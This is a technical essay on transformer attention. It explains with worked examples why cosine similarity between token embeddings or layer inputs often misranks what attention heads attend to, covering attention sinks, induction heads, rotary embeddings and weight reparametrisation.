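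In the simple case above, the shared mean narrows the range of the cosines but keeps their order. When the deviations from the mean differ in length, the order can also change. Suppose the query token is $(3, 1, 0)$ and the shared component is $(3, 0, 0)$. A key token at $(3, 1.5, 1.5)$ has a cosine of 0.90 with the query token, and one at $(3, 0, 0.1)$ has a cosine of 0.95. Without the shared component, the cosines are 0.71 and 0. The second key token ranked higher only because it is so close to the mean.

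### Which parts of the mean reach the attention weights

The softmax ignores any amount that it finds in all of a query's scores, so much of the shared component has no effect on attention. Write each layer input as the mean plus a deviation, $x = \mu + \tilde{x}$ and $y = \mu + \tilde{y}$. The unscaled score then has four terms:

$$x^T M y = \mu^T M \mu + \tilde{x}^T M \mu + \mu^T M \tilde{y} + \tilde{x}^T M \tilde{y}.$$

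| Term | Varies with | Effect on attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu^T M \mu$ | Nothing | None: the softmax cancels it |
| $\tilde{x}^T M \mu$ | The query token | None: the softmax cancels it |
| $\mu^T M \tilde{y}$ | The key token | Favours the same keys for every query |
| $\tilde{x}^T M \tilde{y}$ | Both | Matches particular queries with particular keys |

With $M = I$ and no scaling, the query token $(3, 1, 0)$ scores 10 with an exact copy of itself and 9 with $(3, 0, 1)$. After subtracting the mean $(3, 0, 0)$ from each token, the scores are 1 and 0. The attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27 in both cases, but the cosines change from 1 and 0.9 to 1 and 0.

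The key-only term is zero in that example because the deviations are at right angles to the mean and $M$ keeps them so. Now let $M$ also pair the query token's first coordinate with the key token's third, with a weight of 0.5. The long shared component turns this entry into a bonus of 1.5 for $(3, 0, 1)$, whatever the query's own deviation is. That key now scores 10.5, which is higher than the exact copy's score. The key-only term grows in proportion to the mean, so its size needs checking in each head, although one reader of the GPT-Neo puzzle who wrote out the same four terms suggested that it is small and probably safe to ignore.

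Averaging a key's score over all queries gives $\mu^T M y$, which is the key-only term plus a constant. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) adds a learned number to each key's scores, the same for every query. This number came to approximate the key's average score over queries, more closely in deeper layers, although nothing forced it to. This suggests that these models use preferences for certain keys regardless of the query, and use them more in deeper layers.

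Bias vectors have a similar effect. With $q = W_Q x + b_Q$ and $k = W_K y + b_K$,

$$q^T k = x^T M y + x^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T W_K\, y + b_Q^T b_K.$$

Both terms with the key bias $b_K$ are the same for all of a query's keys, so they cancel in the softmax. The query bias remains in the term $b_Q^T W_K\, y$, which again favours the same keys for every query.

Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved that the key bias cancels out of attention. They then replaced the biases of fine-tuned RoBERTa-large models with random numbers between −5 and 5. On SST-2, a sentiment classification test, random key biases left accuracy at 96.4%, while random query biases lowered it to 70.1%. GPT-2 small reached the same loss whether it was trained with or without key biases. The drop in accuracy shows that large, wrong query biases do harm, but it doesn't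 measure how much the trained query biases contribute.

A model without bias vectors can get the same preference from its inputs. A query bias of $W_Q \mu$ would add exactly the key-only term $\mu^T M \tilde{y}$ for each key's deviation. Menary and colleagues note that, in general, a constant direction in the input can reproduce the part of a bias that the softmax does not cancel.

These cancellations depend on position entering only through the input vectors. With rotary embeddings, even a constant vector's contribution varies with the distance between tokens.

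### Mean queries and mean keys that point apart

A shared mean $\mu$ gives typical inputs a positive cosine, but a head can still give them a negative score. Without biases or rotation, a head's average query is $W_Q \mu$ and its average key is $W_K \mu$. If these two vectors have a negative cosine, then $\mu^T M \mu$ is negative, and so is the score between two typical tokens.

*KEYDIFF* (Park, Jones and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for deciding which earlier tokens' keys to delete from a language model's cache when memory runs short. It reports that most keys lay within a small angle of the mean key and most queries within a small angle of the mean query, while the two means had a negative cosine similarity in every head. Key lengths were tightly clustered, so differences in length influenced the attention scores less than direction did.

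In such a head, a key scores well by differing from the other keys. Let the mean key have cosine $\alpha < 0$ with a query, and let some other key have cosine $\beta > 0$ with it. Park and colleagues prove a bound that simplifies to

$$\cos(\text{mean key},\, \text{this key}) \;\le\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta - \alpha)^2.$$

For $\alpha = -0.7$ and $\beta = 0.7$ the bound is 0.02, so a key that matches the query this well must be nearly at right angles to the mean key or further away. The converse doesn't follow, because a key can be far from both the mean key and the query. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, more distinctive keys did tend to receive more attention. The rank correlation between a key's distinctiveness and the attention it receives averaged 0.94, and was between 0.90 and 0.97 in each of the 24 layers listed. Distinctiveness is a single number per key that doesn't depend on the query,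 so the keys that receive the most attention overall can largely be predicted without comparing them to any query.

The input cosine can rank keys in the reverse of the order attention gives them here. Let $M$ multiply only the shared first coordinate by −1, and take the query token $(3, 1, 0)$ again. An exact copy of this token has a cosine of 1 and a score of −8. The token $(1, 0, 3)$, which is just as long but has less of the shared component, has a cosine of 0.3 and a score of −3, so it receives 148 times as much attention as the copy.

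*Attention Under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) measured the same geometry in three models of about 8 billion parameters. The table gives the cosine between the mean query and the mean key.

| Model | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.584 | −0.725 | −0.681 | −0.688 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.068 | −0.146 | 0.024 | −0.143 |
| Ministral 3 8B | −0.724 | −0.628 | −0.613 | −0.658 |

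Llama and Ministral fit Park and colleagues' description, but Qwen3 does not. Its means are almost at right angles, and in two of the four layers their cosine is slightly positive. Park and colleagues' statement that the means are opposed in all heads of decoder-only models is too broad. Qwen3 normalises its queries and keys, but this alone wouldn't explain the difference, because normalised vectors can be just as opposed as unnormalised ones. Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem why training produces opposed means.

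They also compared individual query-key pairs. For their detailed plots, they gave each model 8,192 tokens and measured the cosines between the last 256 queries of one head and 7,935 earlier keys, after the model's own normalisation and rotation. They left out the first token's key, and the remaining cosines were small in absolute value, even for the best-matching pairs. A head can still discriminate sharply between keys that all have low cosines with the query. Their estimates for most configurations imply that nearly all the cosines fall in a range roughly 0.6 wide, and they put typical query and key lengths at 15 to 20. With those lengths and a head dimension of 128, a difference of 0.1 in cosine changes the score by 2.0 to 3.5, which multiplies the attention weight by 7 to 34.

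### The first token

Chen and colleagues left out the first key because the first token is usually an attention sink, meaning that it receives a large share of attention whatever its content. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average across 64-token texts.

| Model | Natural text (% of heads) | Random tokens | One token repeated |
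|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

Since random tokens produce almost as many sinks in the LLaMA models, similarity of meaning can't be the cause. The results in the last column arise because the LLaMA and Mistral models add no position vectors to their inputs, so repeating one token gives every position the same running vector. All positions are then equally sink-like and share the attention.

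From about the second layer of LLaMA3-8B on, the first token's running vector is far longer than those of other tokens, but its keys are shorter than average. Gu and colleagues split the scores into lengths and cosines and found that a high cosine between the queries and the first key produces the sink, despite the small product of their lengths. *SinkRouter* (2026) also finds short first-token keys, and *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports sink keys of nearly zero length in models that process several kinds of media, again with high query-key cosines.

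*SinkRouter* infers from the short keys that the queries probably point towards them. That inference is unreliable where ordinary scores are negative. If a typical key scores −6, a key of length zero scores 0 and gets about 400 times the weight, even though it has no direction. Gu and colleagues measured the cosines directly, which is better evidence for alignment.

Sun and colleagues trace the unusual keys to the inputs. In Llama and Qwen models, an early layer writes enormous values into a few coordinates of the sink token's running vector, often several orders of magnitude above the usual size. These values persist until a late layer cancels them. While they persist, normalisation shrinks everything else in the vector, so the layer input is close to zero outside those few coordinates and nearly the same in every text. Each head can learn to give this almost constant input a key that scores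 highly with its queries. Sinks can also form without the enormous values, since changing the normalisation removed the values but left the sinks in place.

The input cosine does not reflect how much attention a sink receives. In a model of width 4,096, if the sink's normalised input lies entirely along one coordinate and an ordinary token's input has entries of typical size 1, their cosine is about $\pm 1/\sqrt{4096}$, or $\pm 0.016$. Unless ordinary tokens also have large values in the sink's coordinates, the sink scores as low as an unrelated token, even though the head may give it most of its attention.

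Gu and colleagues describe the sink as acting like a "key bias", an extra key that can receive attention that isn't needed on other tokens. This key bias is different from the vector $b_K$, which the softmax cancels. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), when Gu and colleagues added learnable keys of this kind to a model, the sink moved from the first token to the added keys.

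### Which correction repairs which error

Comparing a cosine with a baseline from random pairs shows whether it is high for a given model and layer. For example, 0.9 is ordinary among GPT-Neo's token embeddings but far above average among GPT-2's. Pan and colleagues subtracted such a baseline in their study of vision models. But subtracting the same number from every cosine can't improve the ranking of a query's keys, because it leaves their order unchanged.

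Centring, which subtracts the mean vector before taking the cosine, can change the order of tokens by similarity because it removes the advantage of those that merely lie close to the mean. But one mean may not be enough. A comment on *Mech Interp Puzzle 1* cites a 2021 study by Cai and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 small's running vectors form two separate clusters. When they centred each cluster on its own mean, the average cosine fell to nearly 0 in all layers. If the vectors come from before normalisation, the mean should also exclude the sink. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a first token whose vector is 1,000 times as long as the rest moves the mean by the full length of an ordinary vector.

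Centring also discards the key-only term, which does affect attention. The fair comparison for a centred cosine is with scores that have each key's average over queries subtracted. Apart from terms that the softmax cancels, these scores contain only the part that matches particular queries with particular keys. A centred cosine that tracks this part well may still predict the attention weights poorly.

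Excluding the sink removes one large error without changing the relative weights of the other keys, because the ratio of two attention weights depends only on those two keys' scores. This matters most when the goal is to find which key ranks first or to correlate cosines with the attention weights themselves. In a rank correlation over a thousand keys, a single misplaced token has little effect. Park and colleagues note that the sink's position can vary between heads and layers, so looking for keys that receive heavy attention from nearly every query is safer than always dropping the first position.

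None of these steps accounts for key length. Replacing the cosine with the dot product of the layer inputs doesn't help either, because normalisation has already made the inputs nearly equal in length. The keys still differ in length, and computing their lengths requires $W_K$.

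## Position and context change what is compared

Centring a cosine or leaving out the sink doesn't change which vectors the cosine compares, and that choice matters too. Before normalisation, a layer input is the sum

$$h = e + p + o_1 + o_2 + \dots$$

of the token embedding $e$, a position vector $p$ (in models that use one) and the outputs $o_1, o_2, \dots$ of all earlier layers. These outputs can carry information about neighbouring words, the token's place in the text and its role there. The cosine of two token embeddings ignores everything except $e$.

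Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a head whose attention depends on context that token embeddings leave out. They gave a 40-layer language model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head, in layer 26, put about 65% of its attention on the right places in earlier lines of the same category. With four categories, attention spread evenly over the lines would put about 25% there. Every query in this test comes from a colon, and all colons have the same token embedding, so token-embedding cosine ranks the earlier tokens identically for every colon, even though the head attends to different ones depending on the line's category.

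### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. Olsson and colleagues define it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where it attends to the token that followed the current token last time and makes the model more likely to predict that token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally".

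*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the computation into five steps. The simplest version for this prompt is as follows.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Sally" attends to the token just before it, the first "Aunt".
2. This head adds the identity of "Aunt" to the running vector at "Sally".
3. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at the second "Aunt" from that token's own identity. It forms its key at "Sally" from what the previous-token head wrote there.
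4. The query and the key both encode "Aunt", so their score is high.
5. The induction head copies the identity of "Sally" to the second "Aunt", which raises the probability of "Sally" as the next word.

Step 4 matches the current token with the token *before* the attended token. Olsson and colleagues call information about the attended token itself "quite irrelevant" to the attention pattern.

A small model of the layer inputs shows what this does to the cosine. Let each input have two halves, one for the token's own identity and one for its predecessor's. Give different words orthogonal vectors of length 1, and let the head compare the first half of the query token's input with the second half of the key token's:

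$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The query token is the second "Aunt", whose predecessor is a comma.

| Key token | Predecessor | Token-embedding cosine | Layer-input cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second "Aunt" (itself) | comma | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First "Aunt" | "visiting" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Sally" | "Aunt" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both cosines rank "Sally" last, although it is the only one of the three with a positive score. The layer input at "Sally" contains the information the head needs, but in different directions from those that hold "Aunt" in the query token's input. If the previous-token head wrote into the same directions as the token embeddings, the cosine for "Sally" would rise to 0.5 and tie with the first "Aunt". The head could then no longer distinguish a token that *is* "Aunt" from one that *follows* "Aunt".

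In the induction heads of the small models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the matrix that compares the current token with the token before each key has positive eigenvalues, so the head tends to attend to keys whose preceding token resembles the current one. Cosine similarity between token embeddings may therefore work as a proxy for these heads if the researcher compares the current token with the token before each key.

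Studies of larger models provide evidence for the same route. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined GPT-2 small on sentences in which a name occurs twice. Two heads that attend mainly to the previous token, L4H11 and L2H2, affected the answer through the induction heads' keys. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models and measured how often the model's top prediction correctly continued a repeated sequence.

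| Model | Intact | Previous-token heads removed | Matched random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The result is clearest in Pythia. In OLMoE, removing random heads caused most of the same damage, and OLMo's initial accuracy was so low that a one-point drop means little.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues split the scores of the relevant heads into contributions from pairs of interpretable features. When the aunt's name was "Mary Sue" and the prompt ended in "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature in the query token matched a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key token. Both tokens also had a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle, and this match contributed independently to the score. That shared property would tend to raise the cosine between the layer inputs too, so the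 cosine could reflect part of what these heads respond to. The previous-token step also depended partly on content. In the heads that carried "Aunt" to "Sally", a "first name" feature in the query token matched a key-token feature for titles that precede names.

In a second kind of induction head, the final comparison involves only positions. Olsson and colleagues report evidence for it in GPT-2, and *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes both kinds. An earlier duplicate-token head attends from the second "Aunt" to the first and copies its position vector. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and matches it with the position vector at "Sally". *Interpretability in the Wild* looked for earlier heads that act through the induction heads' queries, as this mechanism requires, and found no significant effect. The position-based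 mechanism therefore seems to matter little for that task in GPT-2 small, though it may matter elsewhere.

### A different matrix for every distance

GPT-2's layer inputs contain position information. Models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 instead use rotary position embeddings, according to *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025). These embeddings encode position by rotating the queries and keys, without changing the layer inputs. So in the first layer, two occurrences of "the" have identical inputs, with a cosine similarity of exactly 1, but the same query can score them very differently.

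Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, set out the computation. The model divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates. At position $i$, it turns each pair by $i$ times that pair's own fixed angle. Write $R_i$ for all these rotations together. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$,

$$(R_i q)^T (R_j k) = q^T R_{j-i}\, k,$$

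because undoing a turn of $i$ steps and then making one of $j$ steps leaves a turn of $j - i$ steps. If the key lies $n$ tokens before the query, the score is therefore

$$s = \frac{x^T M_n\, y}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad M_n = W_Q^T R_{-n} W_K.$$

The interaction matrix depends on the distance between query and key, and the candidate keys for one query all lie at different distances, so the head compares each key with the query through a different matrix. The plain product $W_Q^T W_K$ is $M_0$, which applies only when a token's query is compared with its own key. The symmetry scores that Saponati and colleagues computed for LLaMA and Mistral models describe this unrotated matrix. Even when $W_Q = W_K$, which makes $M_0$ symmetric, the matrices for other distances generally have a skew-symmetric part.

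For a single pair that turns by $g$ radians per token, the contribution to the unscaled score is

$$(q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2)\cos(ng) + (q_1 k_2 - q_2 k_1)\sin(ng).$$

*Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) writes the whole score as a sum of cosine and sine terms of this kind. If the query and key parts point the same way, the sine term is zero. In the fastest-rotating pair, where $g = 1$, a key three tokens back then contributes $\cos(3) = -0.99$ times the unrotated product, so a perfect match lowers the score by almost as much as it would raise it at distance zero. If the parts are at right angles, they contribute nothing at distance zero but can contribute 0.91 times the product of their lengths at distance two. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where"* describes this as mixing content and position, because the angle between query and key, which depends on the tokens, also determines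 the distance at which the pair contributes most.

### Which rotations leave content matching intact

The pairs rotate at speeds from 1 radian per token down to about $1/\theta$, where $\theta$ is 10,000 in the original design and 500,000 in Llama 3. Rotation multiplies the contribution of an aligned pair by $\cos(ng)$, which the table lists.

| Radians per token | 1 token back | 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
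|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | −0.99 | 0.86 | 0.56 | −0.95 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.84 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Only slowly rotating pairs match content in nearly the same way at every distance. To keep the factor at 0.9 or above, a pair can turn by no more than 0.45 radians in total. With a head dimension of 128, 10 of the 64 pairs meet that condition at every distance up to 1,000 tokens when $\theta = 10{,}000$, and 26 do when $\theta = 500{,}000$.

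To see which pairs Gemma 7B, a Google language model, relies on, Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each pair's part of the queries and keys. This length limits how much the pair can contribute to a score. The slow pairs' parts were much longer in every layer. The model also used the fast pairs, mainly in the first and last layers, and the heads that relied on them attended by position. In the first layer, head 5 attended to the current token and head 8 to the previous one. A head can attend to the previous token by giving every token the same key and the same query, with the query equal to the key rotated by one step. The previous token's key then lines up with the query whatever the token is, so the cosine similarity of the inputs doesn't affect the score.

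Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow pairs carry meaning. The pairs' lengths alone don't establish this, since a long pair may instead serve an attention sink. For example, one head makes a token attend to an apostrophe just before it. When there is no apostrophe, they believe a slow pair directs the head's attention to the start-of-text marker. Better evidence comes from training 2-billion-parameter Gemma models without the rotation in the slowest quarter of the pairs. Perplexity fell slightly on Wikipedia text, from 4.463 to 4.441, and barely changed on FlanV2, a collection of instruction data, from 6.443 to 6.442. Removing the rotation from the fastest quarter instead raised perplexity on FlanV2 to 6.468. The slow rotations therefore seem unnecessary at the models' context length of 8,000 tokens.

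Even slow pairs rotate substantially over long texts. A pair turning by 1/10,000 radians per token would complete about two full circles over Llama 3's context of 128,000 tokens. Barbero and colleagues think this explains why a larger $\theta$ helps.

Correcting the input cosine for distance would require fitting a discount to each head, and even then the discount would miss how the effect of distance changes with the tokens. Su and colleagues, who invented rotary embeddings, argued that scores decay as tokens move apart, but their argument assumes queries and keys that are already aligned. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance, some key scores highest at exactly that distance. For random, independent queries and keys, the expected score is zero at all distances.

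### Separating content from position

When position is present in the layer inputs, averaging can separate it from content. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) writes each image patch's vector as

$$x = \mu + p + c,$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all images and locations, $p$ is how far the average at this location departs from $\mu$, and $c$ is what remains for this particular image. Putting these sums into $x^T M y$ splits the score into content–content, content–position and position–position terms, plus terms that involve $\mu$. The method then divides each term among the singular modes of $M$ and measures its squared size, or "energy".

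On 5,000 ImageNet images, content–content terms had the most energy in both a supervised ViT and DINOv2, a model trained without labels. Content–position terms came next, and their share was larger in DINOv2. Individual heads and modes tended to specialise in one kind of term. A model can therefore have one head that mainly matches positions and another that mainly matches content, and an input cosine that mixes $p$ and $c$ is a poor measure of the similarity either head uses.

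"Content" here means everything that varies between images at a given location, including what a patch has gathered from its neighbours. The dominance of content–content terms is therefore not a reason to compare the original patch embeddings. It also isn't a reason to use the cosine of the $c$ parts, because $M$ still acts between them. Energy is not the same as a share of attention, because it includes amounts that the softmax cancels.

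The paper's check of the separation is weaker than it appears. Linear classifiers could predict a patch's location almost perfectly from the full vectors in early layers, but did no better than chance with $c$. Subtracting the average at each location makes the average of $c$ zero at every location, which is enough to reduce a linear classifier of this kind to chance. $c$ may still contain traces of position that only a nonlinear classifier could detect.

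Exact copies within one image provide a sharper test. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) used pictures with identical cars in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* Corresponding patches of two such cars have the same patch embedding, so their cosine is 1. Li and colleagues prove that if the patches also had the same position vector, they would have the same queries, keys and attention outputs. A head can therefore favour patches of the same car over their copies only by using position, or information that earlier layers derived from it.

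They then trained a probe of the form $x^T W y$, with a symmetric $W$, to predict from layer inputs whether two patches belong to the same object. In DINOv2-Large, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs, while always answering "different" would be right for 72.6%. It distinguished the identical cars in the middle layers, but increasingly classified them as one object in later layers, where location also became harder to read from the vectors.

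Attention weights correlated with the probe's output at 0.163 and 0.201 in two middle-layer comparisons, so the probe's output accounts for 3 to 4% of the variance in the weights. Some of this correlation may come from proximity, because patches of one object lie close together. Li and colleagues also report that the probe did better than the plain cosine of the same vectors. But a minus sign in their printed formula for the cosine makes a high value count against "same object", and the single constant they trained could not reverse that. Unless the minus sign is a misprint, the comparison is unfair to the cosine.

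### When token embeddings are enough

If a head's scores depend only on which two tokens it compares, the token embeddings contain all the information needed, but their cosine can still rank the keys wrongly. Head L1H5 in GPT-2 small is close to this case. It ignores position but scores a repeated word below a related one, even though a word's embedding has the highest possible cosine with itself. Using token embeddings and using their cosine therefore need separate justifications.

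Cosine similarity between inputs can be a poor proxy for query-key similarity even in the first layer. The two positional heads in Gemma 7B are in that layer, where the inputs are just normalised token embeddings, but the token each head attends to can't be predicted from those embeddings.

A direct test is to place the same two words at many distances and in many texts, and measure how much the head's score for them changes. Each query's average score should be subtracted first, because it doesn't affect the softmax output. Across a varied set of word pairs, the share of the remaining variance that is between pairs is an upper limit on what any function of the two token embeddings can explain. For an induction head that share should be small, because the score between a query at "Aunt" and a key at "Sally" is high when "Sally" follows an earlier "Aunt" and low elsewhere.

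Interventions can show where the remaining variation comes from. The study of L1H5, for example, averaged out position vectors and earlier attention. A rotary model has no position vectors to average out, so the equivalent test holds the layer inputs fixed and recomputes the scores with $R_{-n}$ set to the identity. If removing the effects of both position and earlier attention doesn't change the ranking of the keys, any remaining disagreement with the token-embedding cosine comes from $W_Q$ and $W_K$ or from what the feed-forward blocks did to each token on its own.

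## Comparing queries and keys directly

Applying $W_Q$ and $W_K$ before comparing tokens avoids the errors that come from leaving these matrices out. Each token then has a query and a key, which allows three comparisons: query with key, key with key, and query with query.

The small model of an induction head above shows how comparing two queries or two keys differs from comparing a query with a key, the only comparison that enters the attention score. In the model, a token's query encodes its own identity and its key encodes the identity of its predecessor. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt Mary". The query at the second "Aunt" matches the key at "Sally", so the head attends from that "Aunt" to "Sally". The keys at "Sally" and "Mary" are identical because both names follow "Aunt", so every query gives them the same score. The queries at the two "Aunt"s are also identical,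 so both give any key the same score. But the query at "Mary" doesn't match the key at "Sally", so the score between them is 0. Similar keys mean that two tokens match the same queries, and similar queries mean that they match the same keys.

### Query with key

For a single query, the cosine between query and key ranks the keys as the dot product does, unless the keys differ in length.

*AttentionViz* uses this relationship to plot all of a head's queries and keys in one scatterplot, where a query and key that are close together should have a high score. *AttentionViz* checks this by computing the rank correlation between cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) and dot product in each head. High dot products should go with small distances, so a correlation of −1 means perfect agreement.

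| Model | Data | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Sentences | −0.938 |
| GPT-2 | Sentences | −0.792 |
| ViT, 32-pixel patches | Photographs | −0.873 |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | Photographs | −0.884 |

These correlations test the cosine between queries and keys, not the cosine between inputs. A head with $W_Q = I$ and $W_K = -I$ would rank inputs of equal length in the reverse order of their input cosine, but it would still get a perfect correlation of −1 here.

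Once the queries and keys are computed, their dot product is as easy to calculate as their cosine similarity. The reason to use a distance instead of the dot product is to draw a scatterplot, which requires one.

The plots show what some heads compare. *AttentionViz* gave a vision transformer synthetic images with gradients of colour and brightness. One head arranged colourful patches by hue and another arranged black-and-white patches by brightness, and the attention maps were consistent with this. The input cosine for two patches is a single number, so it couldn't separate similarity in hue from similarity in brightness.

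### Moving the two clouds together

In the raw plots, queries and keys sometimes form two separate clouds, as expected when the mean query and mean key point in different directions. In GPT-2, the clouds can also differ greatly in size. *AttentionViz* corrects both problems without changing any attention weights.

It first multiplies every query in a head by a number $c$ and divides every key by $c$, so the dot products stay the same. It then adds one vector $v$ to all the keys, chosen so that the two clouds have the same centre. The shift changes the dot products to

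$$q^T (k + v) = q^T k + q^T v.$$

The last term is the same for all of a query's keys, so the softmax cancels it.

Scaling alone doesn't change any cosine, but scaling followed by the shift does. Write $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ for the head's mean query and mean key. After both steps, a key points in the direction of

$$(k - \bar k) + c^2\, \bar q,$$

so $c$ controls how much of the mean query enters every key. *Visualizing Attention*, a project page from the same laboratory, describes how to choose it. The project tried seven values between 0.2 and 5 in each head. Its main criterion selects the value that brings the correlation between distance and dot product closest to −1, with the closest pairs counting most. (Another criterion is meant to equalise the typical lengths of queries and keys, but the ratio in its description is upside down.)

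The distances in the plots are thus tuned to agree with the dot products. The shift could also inflate the agreement, because it adds $q^T v$ to each dot product, an amount that differs between queries but has no effect on attention. If a correlation uses shifted keys and pools pairs from many queries, it increases when the cosine tracks this irrelevant amount. Computing the correlation separately for each query would avoid the problem.

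A strong rank correlation also doesn't require large cosines, and those that Chen and colleagues measured in recent models were small.

### A matrix that changes the angles but not the scores

Comparing keys with keys has a more basic problem, because many different sets of keys produce exactly the same scores. The reason is the change of weights that leaves singular modes alone: $W_Q$ becomes $A^T W_Q$ and $W_K$ becomes $A^{-1} W_K$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix with $d_{\text{head}}$ rows and columns. Each query becomes $A^T q$ and each key becomes $A^{-1} k$. Their dot product is

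$$(A^T q)^T (A^{-1} k) = q^T A A^{-1} k = q^T k.$$

The model's outputs don't change at all. (If the model has bias vectors, they need the same multiplication.) The angles, however, do change. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and take one query and two keys.

| | Original weights | After moving $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| First key | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
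| Second key | (1, 1) | (0.1, 10) |
| Cosine between the two keys | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Cosine of the query with the first key | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Cosine of the query with the second key | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Unscaled scores | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

The two keys were fairly similar and are now almost at right angles. Using the inverse of $A$ instead would give them a cosine above 0.999. A suitable matrix can give any two keys any cosine strictly between −1 and 1, unless they point in the same or opposite directions. One can also make 64 linearly independent keys in a 64-dimensional head orthogonal to each other. The same argument applies to queries.

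The cosine between query and key can also change while the attention scores stay the same. In the table, it ranks the second key higher with one set of weights and the first key higher with the other, although the scores favour the second key both times. Only the sign of the cosine is fixed, because the dot product stays the same and vector lengths are positive. The correlations in *AttentionViz* therefore depend on the particular weights that training produced, and an equivalent set of weights could give different correlations.

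Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, turn this into a general rule: if rewriting the weights changes a quantity but not what the model computes, the quantity is a property of the weights, not of the model. By this rule, angles among keys or among queries are not properties of the model. Their proof uses only a uniform rescaling, which changes dot products but not cosines. An uneven matrix such as the one above also changes cosines, which completes the argument.

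They also point out that this change does not affect the running vectors. Input cosines therefore stay the same, even if they predict the scores badly.

### What rotary embeddings and normalisation rule out

Rotary embeddings leave much less room for such a matrix. They place a rotation between query and key, so the unscaled score at distance $n$ becomes $q^T R_{-n} k$. Moving $A$ changes this to

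$$q^T A R_{-n} A^{-1} k.$$

The scores stay the same at every distance only if $A R_{-n} = R_{-n} A$ for every $n$. Because the pairs of coordinates rotate at different speeds, $A$ can't mix one pair with another and can only rotate and rescale within each pair. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) gives the same result, one rotation and one positive factor per pair, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) states that its description of the allowed changes is complete. With a head dimension of 128, $A$ has 128 free parameters instead of 16,384.

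*GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing weights at lower precision, uses rotations to shrink extreme values. It leaves out the query-key rotations because one angle per pair can't do much. But rescaling the pairs is enough to make key cosines arbitrary. For example, the keys $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ consist of two pairs each, and multiplying the first pair by 0.1 and the second by 10 reduces their cosine from 0.71 to 0.01. Rotary embeddings fix the angle between two keys *within* each pair, but not how much each pair counts in the overall cosine.

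Normalising the queries and keys places a stronger restriction on $A$. Without learned gains, the head's score is a constant times the query-key cosine, so $A$ must preserve that cosine for every query and key. This is possible only if $A^{-1}$ changes the length of every key by the same factor, so $A^{-1}$ must be a rotation or reflection times a constant. Such matrices also preserve the angles between keys, so the cosine between two keys becomes well defined.

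Learned gains restore some freedom to change the angles among keys without changing the attention scores. For example, the gains might multiply one coordinate of every query by 10 and the same coordinate of every key by 0.1, and the two factors would cancel in the score. (In a rotary model, both coordinates of a pair need the same factor for the cancellation to hold.) Comparing keys after normalisation but before the gains avoids this distortion of the angles.

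### The same problem outside attention

Recommender systems often give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Training compares users with items, just as an attention head compares queries with keys, and never compares two items with each other. Practitioners still use the cosine between two items' vectors to find similar items.

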